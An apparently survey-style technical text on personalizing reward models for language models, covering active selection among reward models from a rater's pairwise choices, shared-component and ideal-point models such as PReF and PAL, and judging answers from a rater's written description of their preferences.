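For each of the 45 possible pairings of reward models, one study kept the ten pairs of answers with the largest discrepancy between the two models. This gave 450 comparisons, instead of the 10,000 needed to judge every pair of answers. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, acted as the judge and picked the better answer in each comparison. A reward model scored a win when it agreed with the judge and its opponent didn't, and a Bradley-Terry model converted the wins into a ranking. On a sample of 200 comparisons, the judge matched the majority vote of three researchers 94.5% of the time.

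The winner agreed with the judge on 91.6% of its comparisons, while the last-placed model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, agreed on 24.9%. Wu and Lu (2025) report in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* that the same model ranks first overall on RewardBench 2, a standard test with fixed questions. Luo and colleagues take such reversals as a sign that fixed tests overestimate some models. The reversal may also be partly due to the competition containing only extreme disagreements, since a model can do badly on these and still order most ordinary pairs correctly.

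Replacing the judge with a particular rater would make the competition a way to find reward models that match that person's judgments. In one published case, two language models answered the question of what happens if one lemming jumps off a cliff, one fairly briefly and the other more thoroughly. The reward model scored the shorter answer higher, while the judge preferred the longer one. Luo and colleagues counted this as a failure of the reward model, but its choice was correct for a rater who likes short answers.

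The selection formula would need to change for this purpose because it measures differences in the strength of a preference as well as its direction. Suppose A scores two answers 0.9 and 0.1, while B scores them 0.5 and 0.4. The discrepancy is 0.7, but both models score the same answer higher, so the rater's choice can't distinguish them. If A scores another pair 0.6 and 0.4 and B scores it 0.4 and 0.6, the discrepancy is only 0.4, but the rater's choice separates the models. Considering only pairs on which the two models rank the answers differently would be better.

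The competition also sets all its questions in advance and uses as many on the two worst models as on the two best. That makes sense for a complete ranking, but someone who only wants the best match would save time by dropping each candidate once it has clearly lost.

### Asking only what identifies the best candidate

CODA, Kay and colleagues' method for using an expert's labels to choose among classifiers, updates its estimates after each label. For each classifier, it keeps a table of how often the classifier gets each category right and which mistakes it makes. Before the expert labels anything, CODA fills in these tables by treating the classifiers' combined predictions as provisional correct labels.

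CODA uses the tables to calculate the probability that each classifier is the most accurate. For each label the expert might give an unlabeled item, it provisionally updates the tables, recalculates the probabilities and measures the remaining uncertainty about which classifier is best. It then asks the expert to label the item expected to reduce that uncertainty the most. This criterion ignores details that don't affect the choice of classifier, such as exactly how bad the weaker ones are.

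CODA beat five other methods on 18 of 26 tasks. In over half the cases, it needed fewer than 25 labels to find a classifier within one percentage point of the best. But it did badly on two tasks. On CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatically acceptable, its accumulated regret over 100 questions was 6.1 times that of choosing questions at random. The categories were unbalanced, and CODA eventually chose a classifier that always gave the same answer. On CivilComments, a test of detecting toxic comments, the best classifier was 98% accurate on the common category but only 54% on the rare one, and CODA initially underrated it.

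CODA starts by treating the majority view as provisionally correct. This makes sense when there is a true label, and Kay and colleagues found that it contributed a lot to CODA's success. It is riskier for matching a rater's taste, because it favors the candidates closest to the average, which are the wrong ones for an unusual rater. A program could still start this way if it gave the majority view little weight, so that a few answers could overturn it.

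The tables would also need to change, because the categories in a pairwise comparison are just "first answer" and "second answer", and their order is arbitrary. A table of how well each reward model predicts the rater's choices on coding, advice or fiction would be more useful.

*Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2026) extends active selection from classifiers to language models. Its method, Select-LLM, chooses which prompts to annotate to find the best language model for a given collection of prompts, rather than the best match for a person. Across 23 datasets, it needed up to 81.8% fewer annotations than the strongest alternative.

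### AMPLe and halving the space of preferences

A list of eight candidates may not include a close match for the rater. *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) presents AMPLe, a method that searches a continuous range of possibilities instead. AMPLe starts with reward functions for separate attributes, such as harmlessness, helpfulness and humor. A rater's profile is a set of weights on these attributes that add up to one. Someone with weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, respectively, cares mostly about helpfulness.

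With three attributes, all possible profiles form a triangle with one attribute at each corner. For any two answers, a straight line across the triangle separates the profiles that favor the first from those that favor the second. AMPLe picks the pair whose line comes closest to dividing its current belief in half.

After the rater chooses, AMPLe multiplies the probability of each profile that agrees with the choice by 1 − γ and the probability of every other profile by γ, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With γ = 0.2, this is the same update as in the eight-candidate example. Because γ is above zero, no profile's probability ever reaches zero.

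The more common update takes its probabilities from a Bradley-Terry curve. Oh and colleagues found that this can push the estimate toward a corner of the triangle, making a rater look more single-minded than they are. They proved that with random questions, this estimate may not settle on the true profile however many answers it gets.

AMPLe was tested on simulated raters, who gave wrong answers about 10% of the time in a chatbot task and 20% in a summarization task. Its personalized answers won 83.9% of comparisons against those from a version that also halved the belief but used the usual update. With four attributes, the estimate converged within 20 questions when raters made no mistakes and within 40 when they made some.

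These simulated raters had preferences of the form AMPLe assumes. A real rater who cares about length or formatting would not match any weighting of harmlessness, helpfulness and humor. Oh and colleagues also acknowledge a further limitation, that tastes may change with the task.

Halving can also choose pairs that are too similar to compare reliably, as happened with the plate-reaching robot. It considers only where the line cuts the triangle, and two nearly identical answers can divide the triangle as evenly as two very different ones. An even split would always be the most informative question if raters were equally likely to make a mistake on every pair, but AMPLe's simulated raters, like real people, made more mistakes on pairs they valued almost equally. Leaving out pairs whose answers score almost the same on every attribute would avoid the worst cases.

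### UserAlign and the noise-free assumption

UserAlign, which Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) describe in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, uses a person's choices to find an answer and not a reward model. A generator first produces a pool of answers to one prompt. The method describes each answer y by a list of numbers φ(y), its features, and assumes that the person's reward for it is a weighted sum, θ · φ(y). The weights θ are unknown. UserAlign keeps track of which weights are still possible, and each round goes as follows:

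1. Find the weights that best fit the person's choices so far. The answer with the highest reward under these weights is the current favorite.
2. Among all the weights still possible, find the rival answer that could beat the favorite by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is no more than a threshold ε, stop and return the favorite. Otherwise, ask the person to choose between the favorite and the rival.

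The theoretical version keeps all weights that fit the choices nearly as well as the best ones. If L(θ) is the total Bradley-Terry penalty and θ̂ the best fit, this confidence set contains every θ with

L(θ) ≤ L(θ̂) + β

provided the weights are no larger than a fixed limit. The formula for β ensures that the set contains the true weights throughout with a probability of at least 95%, as long as the person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

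This guarantee requires a very large β. With 64 features and the paper's settings, β is over 700 after 20 questions, but 20 choices can make the penalties for any two sets of weights differ by at most 60. By the same formula, the set can't exclude any weights until the person has answered about 450 questions. In the experiments, this version usually reached the cap of 199 questions without stopping.

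Pădurean and colleagues treat every choice as correct. If the person prefers one answer to another, UserAlign discards all weights that imply the opposite. Their reason is that the sessions are short and concern a single task, for which people usually have clear and stable preferences.

When models use few features, each choice eliminates many of the remaining ones. One worked example of UserAlign describes dinner suggestions by two features, spiciness and how plant-based they are. A simulated person who avoids meat and spicy food first chose between Thai green curry and ribeye steak, then between chickpea curry and vegetable risotto. After these two choices, UserAlign returned the risotto.

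The larger tests used 64 features for text and 512 for images, taken from general-purpose models that convert text or pictures into numbers. GPT-4o-mini played the users, following short descriptions of their tastes. The success rate is how often the user preferred the final answer to the generator's default one. With ε set to zero, the results were:

| Topic | Answers in pool | Average questions | Success rate |
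|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 20 | 19.1 | 98.7% |
| Travel | 20 | 20.7 | 100% |
| Questions from an existing preference dataset | 20 | 21.1 | 96.3% |
| Images | 40 | 49.3 | 94.7% |

These question counts are no better than those of a simple knockout tournament. Finding the best of 20 answers without knowing how they relate takes 19 comparisons, because each of the other 19 has to lose at least once. With 64 features and only 20 answers, almost any ranking fits some set of weights, so the features alone rule out very few rankings.

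UserAlign saves questions by accepting a small possible loss. With ε at 0.5, it needed 11.4 questions for food and still succeeded every time. On the existing dataset, it stopped after 5.0 questions, with a success rate of 84.8%. In a test with 1,000 answers about food, its success rate was 96.7% after 20 questions, far too few to compare them all, so beating the default answer is clearly much easier than finding the person's favorite.

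Pădurean and colleagues also recruited 960 crowd workers, half of whom played a described person while the other half followed their own tastes. In the second group, 85.8% preferred UserAlign's choice to the default after ten questions about food, and 82.4% did after 20 questions about images. An answer picked at random from the pool beat the default 43.8% of the time for food and 42.3% for images. Random questions followed by the same kind of fitting raised those rates to 76.7% and 79.2%. UserAlign did somewhat better with people playing a role, at 89.2% for food and 90.0% for images, perhaps because a short description gives more consistent guidance than a person's own taste.

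UserAlign starts over with each prompt, but the weights it learns define a rough reward model, and Pădurean and colleagues suggest using earlier sessions to shorten later ones. The same three steps could choose among ready-made reward models by testing the current favorite against its strongest rival on answers the two rank differently.

### When an early answer is a mistake

In the eight-candidate example, a mistaken first answer lowers the true candidate's probability from 0.125 to 0.05. If the rater then answers correctly and each question divides the total probability evenly, it rises to 0.08, 0.13 and 0.20 over the next three questions. When the true candidate and another candidate disagree on a question, a correct answer multiplies the odds in favor of the true one by four and a mistake divides them by four, so one later correct answer to such a question cancels one mistake. However,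 the program may stop before it has asked enough questions to recover.

AMPLe recovers from wrong answers in the same way. In one run that Oh and colleagues illustrate, a wrong answer in the second round lowered the probability of the profiles near the true one, but their probability began to rise again in the third.

UserAlign discards possibilities permanently, so a mistake can do more damage. If the person's favorite answer loses one comparison by accident, UserAlign discards all the weights that would have ranked it first. When a later choice contradicts the earlier ones, no weights fit them all, and the program falls back on the single best fit. The current favorite has the highest reward under those weights by definition, so no other answer can beat it, and UserAlign immediately stops asking questions even though the contradiction is evidence of a mistake.

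With many features, even this happens rarely, because a contradiction generally requires a cycle (the person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A), and the program tends not to ask about answers that have already lost. If people chose wrongly in 20% of comparisons regardless of how close the answers were, a favorite that had to win three comparisons would win all three only 51% of the time. The usual loss would be smaller than this suggests, because most mistakes happen between answers the person likes about equally.

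Such a loss affects only one answer. But someone who chooses a reward model will use it for many prompts, so permanently eliminating a candidate is harder to justify, especially because raters often contradict themselves on a retest. Keeping every candidate's probability above zero takes a few more questions. A program can also repeat the most decisive comparison with the two answers in the opposite order before it stops.

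### Methods that choose reward models during training

Some programs choose among reward models without asking anyone which answers they prefer. They treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler facing several slot machines. Because every pull costs money, the gambler must balance trying unfamiliar machines against playing the one that has paid best so far.

*LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad et al., 2024) uses a bandit to choose one of four reward models for each batch of training prompts. The language model writes several answers to each prompt, the chosen reward model scores them, and the language model trains on the resulting preferences. The bandit's reward is the negative of the training loss, so it is higher when the language model learns to distinguish clearly between the answers the reward model preferred and those it rejected.

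Language models trained with LASeR averaged 76.3% on three reasoning tests, compared with 74.9% for those trained with the reward model that ranked highest on a public leaderboard. But a low training loss is not evidence that the answers suit a particular person. A reward model that consistently favors long answers may be easy to learn from, and LASeR would then keep selecting it even if the rater wanted short ones.

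Wu and Lu's method, BayesianRouter, chooses a reward model separately for each pair of answers. It first learns from about 50,000 human comparisons which reward models are reliable on which kinds of pairs. During training, it keeps a range of plausible payoffs for each reward model, with the payoff again based on the training loss. It draws one value at random from each range and uses the model with the highest draw, so models with uncertain payoffs still get tried occasionally.

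Wu and Lu found that BayesianRouter's language model beat a common baseline 63.2% of the time on an instruction-following test, compared with 61.9% for the best single reward model and 60.5% for LASeR. They also found that LASeR's bandit algorithm often settled on one reward model after a few batches. Wu and Lu's comparison was harder than Nguyen and colleagues' because Wu and Lu identified the best single model after seeing the results.

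Wu and Lu checked agreement with human judgments in one experiment. They replayed 2,939 labeled comparisons that at least one of the four reward models got right, so a perfect router would have scored 100%. BayesianRouter chose a correct model for 88.2% of the comparisons, while the best single model was correct on 87.7%. The gain is tiny, and the labels don't represent one person's taste.

Routing could still help an individual, since one reward model may predict a rater well on fiction and another on code. A program would have to use the rater's own choices in place of the training loss. It would also need enough choices for each kind of prompt, whereas selecting one model for everything can pool the rater's choices on fiction and code.

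## Building the rater's model from components shared across people

Choosing among finished models can fail even when the candidates together cover everything a rater cares about. Suppose one reward model rewards brevity, another rewards warmth, and they score three answers as follows:

| Answer | Brevity model | Warmth model | 60% brevity, 40% warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 1.8 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
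| C | 0 | 3 | 1.2 |

A rater who wants answers to be both short and warm likes B best. The brevity model puts A first and the warmth model puts C first, so a program that picks one of the two models will never return B, while a program that mixes them will.

A shared-component model is a mixture of this kind. It scores an answer y to a prompt x with a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_dφ_d(x, y)

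The components φ₁ to φ_d are scoring functions shared by all raters, and the weights w₁ to w_d are specific to one rater. Setting one weight to 1 and the rest to 0 gives a single component, so selecting from a fixed set is a special case of this model. The best mixture is therefore at least as good as the best single component, although a mixture with badly estimated weights can be worse.

The main advantage is that fitting a few weights takes much less data than training a whole model. A reward model built on a language model has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, while the methods below fit between two and a few dozen per person. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, found that training a separate model for each simulated user took about 25 times as many answers as fitting weights to reach the same performance.

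AMPLe also searches for a rater's weights, but its designers chose the attributes. The methods in this section learn their components from people's choices, so nobody has to know beforehand what people care about.

### Learning the components and then the weights

Training has two stages. In the first, developers collect comparisons from many people and record who made each one (an anonymous number is enough). A program then adjusts the components and these raters' weights together until the Bradley-Terry model gives a high probability to each person's choices.

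In the second stage, the components stay fixed and a new rater answers some questions. The Bradley-Terry model again gives the chance of each choice, now from this rater's own reward gap between answers A and B:

w₁[φ₁(A) − φ₁(B)] + … + w_d[φ_d(A) − φ_d(B)]

Only the weights have to be fitted, because everything in square brackets is already known. Fitting them is logistic regression, which is a convex problem, so the search can't get stuck at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

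The overall size of the weights also reflects how decisive the rater is. Doubling them all widens every reward gap without changing the ranking, so a rater who often wavers has smaller weights.

### Reward features and the number of raters

Barreto and colleagues call their components reward features. They prove a bound on how far a model's average loss on the training data can be from its average loss over the whole population. With m raters who each judge n pairs, and the loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the gap is at most

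(1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within/n + V_between))]

with probability 1 − δ, where g = ln(2/δ). V_within is how much the loss varies from one comparison to the next for the same rater, on average. V_between is how much the average loss varies from rater to rater.

Extra answers from the same people shrink only the V_within term. With V_within = 0.05, V_between = 0.01 and δ = 5%, the bound is 0.061 for 60 raters judging 1,000 pairs each, and it stays at 0.061 however many more pairs they judge. Spreading the same 60,000 judgments over 600 raters lowers it to 0.014. The bound is smallest when every judgment comes from a newly drawn rater, but that is impractical for learning components because a single answer gives almost no information about a person's weights.

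To test their model, Barreto and colleagues had simulated raters judge about 61,000 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The raters' tastes depended on 13 measurable features of the text, such as its length, its number of adverbs and how many of its words were synonyms of words in the prompt. Each rater either liked or disliked each feature. Without access to these features, the model learned 32 components of its own from the choices of 60 raters, then fitted weights for 500 new raters.

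| Answers from each new rater | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 3 | 57% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 30 | 77% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 90 | 79% |

A pooled model got 63% without asking the new raters anything, so it would have been the better choice for someone willing to answer only five questions. The simulated raters never contradicted themselves, so a perfect model would have reached 100%. After 90 answers, the model built from shared components was still 21 points short of that, which must be due to imperfect components or weights.

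Barreto and colleagues also took the pooled model and refitted only its last layer to each new rater's ten answers. The refitted model is also a weighted sum, with 1,024 components, but its accuracy stayed at 63%. Training that ignores who made each choice puts little pressure on the model to keep the features on which people disagree. Two other models were more flexible, since they weren't limited to this kind of weighted sum, but their accuracy from ten answers was 55% and 52%.

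A second experiment, somewhat closer to human taste, used publicly available reward models as the raters. The program learned from all but one of them, then adapted to the remaining one using 50 of its answers. It matched or clearly beat the pooled model in most cases. But the researchers kept only pairs on which at least three reward models disagreed with the majority, so disagreement was much more common than in ordinary use.

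### PReF and questions written for one rater

Shenfeld and colleagues use the same weighted sum in their method, PReF, but pay more attention to how training can go wrong. In the first stage, the program has to find both the weights and the components, which it multiplies together. Unlike the second stage, this isn't a convex problem, so a bad starting point can lead to a bad solution.

PReF computes its starting values from a table of the training data, with a row for each rater and a column for each pair of answers. A cell contains 1 if the rater chose the first answer and 0 if they chose the second. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique from linear algebra, approximates this table as the product of two much thinner ones. One supplies initial weights for the raters and the other initial component scores for the pairs. PReF then refines both by fitting the Bradley-Terry model.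 When Shenfeld and colleagues started from random numbers instead, the results varied much more from run to run, especially for new users.

The refinement also penalizes large weights. Doubling every component and halving every weight doesn't change any prediction, so without a penalty their values can become extreme.

For a new rater, PReF asks about whatever the earlier questions have tested least. Let d be the list of differences between two answers' component scores. The program keeps a matrix

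H = βI + Σ p(1 − p) ddᵀ

where the sum runs over the questions asked so far, p is the current estimate of the chance that the rater prefers the first answer in each, I is the identity matrix and β is the strength of the penalty. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at 50%, so a question whose outcome was nearly certain adds little. The uncertainty about a possible new question is proportional to √(dᵀH⁻¹d). PReF finds the direction in which this is largest and then has a language model write two answers that differ in that direction, so it doesn't depend on a suitable pair being in the list already. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

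Most of the tests used language models as raters. One dataset, Attributes, had 84 simulated users, each with two of 14 traits, such as a liking for long answers. The other took prompts and user profiles from PRISM. PReF could not use the original PRISM judgments because each participant had rated answers in their own conversations, which left almost every cell of the table empty. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had language models supply 50 judgments per prompt. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, PReF predicted choices 10 to 15% better than a pooled model, as measured by AUC, on which guessing scores 50%.

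They also recruited 28 volunteers, who each chose between two answers to each of 30 prompts. PReF fitted the person's weights to the first 15 choices, and for the other 15 it offered a personalized answer alongside GPT-4o's default one. The volunteers preferred the personalized answer 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. This is encouraging, since the components came entirely from simulated users. But the experiment did not compare the personalized answers with answers adjusted in the same way for everybody. If most people liked slightly more detailed answers than GPT-4o gives, for example, some of the preference for the personalized answers would not be due to tailoring them to the individual.

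### PAL and ideal points

Some tastes don't rise or fall steadily with any one quality. For example, a rater may want answers of about 200 words and dislike both 50 and 500. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) represents such a taste as an ideal point in a space with many dimensions. It places every answer in the same space and predicts that the rater will prefer whichever answer is closer to that point.

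To avoid having to locate each person from scratch, PAL learns K prototype points from many people and places every rater at a weighted average of them. The weights can't be negative, and they add up to one. In the simplest version this is again a weighted sum. If an answer is at y and the rater's ideal point is a = w₁p₁ + … + w_Kp_K, the reward is the negative squared distance:

−‖y − a‖² = −‖y‖² + 2(w₁ y·p₁ + … + w_K y·p_K) − ‖a‖²

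The last term is the same for every answer, so it cancels in any comparison. The first is a component that has the same weight for everyone. The rest is a weighted sum with one component for each prototype. A second version of PAL, which lets the ideal depend on the prompt, is already a weighted sum.

Chen and colleagues prove that, once enough people have contributed to the shared part, a new rater's excess error shrinks in proportion to √(K/m), where K is the number of prototypes and m is the number of answers the rater gives. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many answers, and doubling the number of prototypes doubles the answers needed for the same error. This part of the bound doesn't depend on the size of the underlying language model, which supports the claim that a few weights can be learned from little data.

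The most impressive result comes from summaries of Reddit posts, but the raters' preferences were artificial. Some raters always preferred the longer summary and the others always preferred the shorter one, so in principle a single answer is enough to tell which kind a rater is. After ten answers from each new rater, PAL predicted 91.6% of choices, compared with 92.8% for raters in its training data. A pooled model predicted 55.4%.

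PAL also predicted 70.5% of the choices that real people in its training data made between computer-generated images, compared with 68.0% for the best earlier model. Personalization can't be the main reason for this gain, because Chen and colleagues report that PAL could beat earlier models with only one prototype, which gives everyone the same ideal. They suspect that these raters didn't differ much. When they added red and blue color filters to the images and made half the simulated users prefer each color, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices correctly, compared with 75.4% for a pooled model.

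### When a few answers can't determine the weights

Ten answers can't determine 32 weights, because many different sets of weights will fit them equally well. If every question pairs a long, formal response with a short, casual one, the program can't tell from the rater's choices whether length or formality matters. It therefore has to assume something about the weights. PReF's penalty pulls them toward zero, and a model whose weights are all zero scores every response the same. It would be more sensible to assume that a new rater resembles earlier ones until their answers suggest otherwise.

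In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) learn the starting weights. During training, their program treats each person as new. It adjusts a common set of weights in one small step to fit a tenth of the person's choices, then checks the result on the other nine tenths. It then changes the common weights and the components so that the adjusted model would have done better on that check. A single step from the resulting weights should fit a person's choices much better, though the starting weights may not be the best ones for anybody. The training also gives extra importance to people whose choices the model predicts badly.

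Meta reward modeling was tested on real human judgments, where the differences between methods were much smaller than in the simulations. One dataset had 1,287 PRISM participants with about six conversations each. The other had 40 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, and this time the test used their actual choices. The table shows accuracy for people who weren't in the training data. LoRe is closely related to PReF.

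| Model | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 64.2% | 68.2% |
| PAL | 61.4% | 66.7% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.8% |
| Meta reward modeling, older features | 64.9% | 69.5% |
| Meta reward modeling, newer features | 65.2% | 69.8% |

PAL and LoRe did worse than the pooled model on PRISM. Meta reward modeling did better, but part of its lead in the last row comes from using a newer reward model for its input features. With the older reward model that most competing methods used, it beat the pooled model by 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.3 on the summaries. Without the learned starting point, its accuracy on PRISM fell to 63.1%, below the pooled model. Cai and colleagues also found that using more than two components made hardly any difference.

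They report that accuracy for the worst-served tenth of new PRISM users was 37.9%, well below chance. This may be mostly an effect of small samples. If the model were right 65% of the time for every user, and each user had ten test comparisons, the tenth with the lowest measured accuracy would still average about 37%.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* deals with scarce answers by tracking the uncertainty in its estimate of each rater's tastes. It turns every comparison into a bell curve over possible tastes and multiplies the curves together. Narrower curves count for more, and the combined curve narrows as answers accumulate. Each component also has a bell curve, and the rater's model gives the most weight to the components whose curves are closest to the rater's in position and width.

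The method also makes less confident predictions when a rater's components disagree about a pair of answers. Suppose a rater gives equal weight to two components, and one puts answer A ahead by 3 while the other puts it behind by 1. The average lead is 1, which would normally mean a 73% chance that the rater prefers A. The method divides this lead by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the variance of the components' leads, in this case 4. The chance falls to 65%. The correction never changes which answer is predicted to be preferred, so any gain in accuracy must come from its effect on training, where uncertain cases have less influence.

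On PRISM, variational reward factorization correctly predicted 61.6% of new users' choices, compared with 60.2% for a pooled model and 60.8% for PAL. Its probabilities improved more than its accuracy. The average gap between the predicted chance of a choice and how often people made it fell from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points. Well-calibrated probabilities help a program decide whether to ask another question.

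Relying on earlier raters disadvantages people who are unlike them. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, studied this with simulated students who each asked a tutor 24 questions and chose between two teaching styles each time. The researchers fixed the features beforehand, so the experiment tests only how the weights are fitted. Their program learned from earlier students which combinations of weights were common and how widely students varied. Compared with showing random styles, using this information removed 44% to 48% of the avoidable loss, while learning about each student from scratch removed 27% to 30%.

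Two simpler methods, which learned only what the average earlier student was like, removed just 23% on one group of students, less than learning from scratch did. They apparently pulled unusual students toward an average that didn't suit them. In a simulation where users had nothing in common, even Puech and colleagues' program did 13% worse than learning from scratch until they added a safeguard. The safeguard lets the program use what it learned from earlier users only while that has been improving its predictions. This helps when a population has no common patterns, but it can't protect a single unusual person in a population where the patterns usually help.

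### When a rater's taste lies outside the components

No choice of weights can make a model sensitive to humor if none of its components responds to humor. More answers from the rater won't help, because they only improve the weights. If accuracy stops rising while it is still well below the rater's self-consistency, the components may be missing something that affects the rater's judgments.

PAL also requires a rater's ideal to be an average of the prototypes, so the ideal can't lie beyond them, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If the prototypes favor 100 and 300 words, PAL will treat someone who wants 500 as wanting 300. The models of Barreto and colleagues and of Shenfeld and colleagues allow weights of any size, including negative ones, so they can describe a person who dislikes what everyone else likes.

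Whether the components are good enough depends on who supplied the training data. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) works out how varied those people have to be. If g lists each learned component's error on some answer, the resulting error in a rater's reward is w·g, the sum of those errors multiplied by the rater's weights w. If every training rater gives humor a weight of zero, an error in the humor component doesn't affect any of their rewards, so their choices can't reveal it. The same happens if everyone who likes formal answers likes short ones to exactly the same degree, because the data then show how much people value the combination but not how much they value either part.

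Kang's condition requires the average of (w·g)² over the raters' weights w to stay above zero for every error g that would change which answer is best for someone. Other errors don't matter. A simple way to meet the condition is to have raters whose weights vary in every direction, which takes at least as many raters as components.

If the condition holds, a system that keeps learning as people use it can simply act on its best current estimate and lose only a limited amount of reward in total, however long it runs. Kang proves that if the condition fails, the worst-case losses of any learning system in a broad class grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. In a simulation with ten users and ten components, nearly all the losses came early and the total then leveled off.

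The theorem assumes that rewards are weighted sums, that each person's best answer beats the others by some minimum margin, and that the same users keep coming back. It doesn't cover the harder case here, a newcomer who cares about something no earlier user cared about. But it suggests that hiring many similar annotators is a poor way to build components, in line with Barreto and colleagues' bound.

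Experiments have hardly tested raters whose tastes may not fit the shared components. Barreto and colleagues trained on one mix of tastes and tested on another, and their model's accuracy dropped much less than the pooled model's. But every simulated rater's taste was a combination of the same 13 features. The 28 volunteers in the PReF study are better evidence, because nobody had constructed their tastes from the seven attributes behind the components.

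A model with too many components can also fit the training raters too closely. Barreto and colleagues warn that it may turn into a separate reward model for each training rater, which is no use for anyone else. Something like this may have happened to PReF in the variational reward factorization paper's test on simulated users with very diverse tastes. PReF predicted 94.4% of choices for users in the training data but 81.1% for new users, while a pooled model predicted 90.5% for new users.

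### Components without names

The learned components are just columns of numbers, and the data don't determine what they mean. Take a rater whose reward is three times an answer's formality F plus its brevity B. The same reward can be written with two different components, F + B and F − B:

3F + B = 2(F + B) + 1(F − B)

Both versions make identical predictions for this rater, and the same conversion works for every other rater, so training could end with either pair of components or with countless others. A weight of 2 on the first component therefore doesn't mean that the rater values formality twice as much as anything else.

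Shenfeld and colleagues tried to name their components by giving GPT-4 the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for each. It produced labels such as "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which closely resemble the traits they had given the simulated users. Real people's preferences may not divide into such distinct traits, and a label based on a few extreme answers can fail to describe how a component scores ordinary ones.

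None of this makes the predictions worse, but a rater who sees a weight of −0.4 on component 7 can't tell whether it is right and can correct it only by answering more questions. If one component happens to track flattery, the rater and the developer may both miss it. Barreto and colleagues point out that developers can add their own components for agreed qualities such as safety or factuality. A rater could understand and directly change the weights on those.

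## Describing the rater in words instead of collecting comparisons

A rater can describe their tastes in writing, instead of having a program infer them from their choices. The rater might write "Keep it short, and don't flatter me", and a language model can then judge answers by that text. The rater can read and correct this text, unlike the weight on an unnamed component.

One sentence of description can also replace many comparisons. Identifying one of eight equally likely candidates takes three bits of information. If 20% of a rater's choices differ from the right candidate's predictions, each comparison supplies at most 0.28 bits, so it takes about 11 well-chosen comparisons to supply three bits. If only one of the eight favors short answers, a request for short answers could be enough to identify it.

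Some needs may never come up in a sample of comparisons. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, had 12 people in the UK help write descriptions of themselves so that a language model could answer questions about home energy on their behalf. One participant pointed out that advice to turn down the heating could be a problem because of a health condition. Another would rather be cold than give up beautiful windows. Comparisons of chatbot answers would reveal neither fact unless some happened to be about heating.

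### Writing, interviews and past choices

A description of the rater can be written by the rater, drawn from an interview, or inferred by a language model from the rater's past choices. Only the first two use stated preferences. The third summarizes observed judgments, so its success doesn't show that asking raters about their preferences works.

In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared these sources on part of the PRISM data. They gave OpenAI's language model o3 different information about each participant and had it predict which answers the participant preferred.

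| What the judge knew about the rater | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.4% |
| Self-description | 63.2% |
| Age, job, location and similar facts | 63.3% |
| Ratings of how much factuality, creativity and other qualities matter | 63.6% |
| Persona inferred from past choices | 64.0% |
| Written request for how an AI should behave | 64.2% |
| Persona, ratings and request together | 66.2% |

The written request helped about as much as the inferred persona, and general self-descriptions helped no more than demographic facts. The single sources differed too little for their order to mean much. The combination did better than any single source, which suggests that statements and past choices contain partly different information.

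Writing a good description is hard because the rater has to foresee which cases will matter. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 ask people questions instead. Their 388 participants spent five minutes explaining which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 then predicted their answers to new cases. In every setting, yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than a paragraph written by the participant, although the study was too small to confirm this for the bread question. People generally found answering questions less demanding than writing. For articles, GPT-4's questions also worked better than having people label examples.

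A much longer interview barely helped with a different task. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, had a language model interview 46 adults for about an hour each, then gave them 25 dilemmas with no correct answer. GPT-5 predicted 40.0% of their answers from the full transcripts and 39.2% with no information about the person. Predicting the most common answer for everyone was right 40.7% of the time. Another language model examined 453 of the wrong predictions, and in 85% of them it found nothing in the transcript that separated the person's choice from the alternatives. The interviewer's follow-up questions did help GPT-5 guess people's self-reported personality types, raising its accuracy from 33% to 54%.

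The two studies are compatible because Li and colleagues asked about the task, while Su and colleagues asked about the person's life and character. Knowing that someone values loyalty isn't enough to predict what they will do when loyalty conflicts with honesty. Su and colleagues recommend questions that resemble the decisions to be predicted. For a chatbot user, that would mean asking about concrete answers, which is close to asking for comparisons.

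### How a description becomes a score

The simplest text-based judge is a language model with the description and two answers in its prompt. P-GenRM, the reward model that Zhang and colleagues built, adds some intermediate steps:

1. It takes the current prompt, three of the rater's past choices and any criteria the rater has stated.
2. It writes a persona, a short account of what this rater probably wants in this situation.
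3. It turns the persona into scoring criteria and gives each one a weight.
4. It scores both answers by these criteria and predicts that the rater will choose the one with the higher total.

The criteria can change with the prompt. When one user asked for music recommendations, helpfulness counted for 30 points out of 100, accuracy for 20 and creativity for 10. When the same user asked whether people are really responsible for their immoral actions, accuracy counted for 25 and philosophical openness for 15, and creativity was no longer a separate criterion. A shared-component model, by contrast, uses the same weights for a rater on every prompt.

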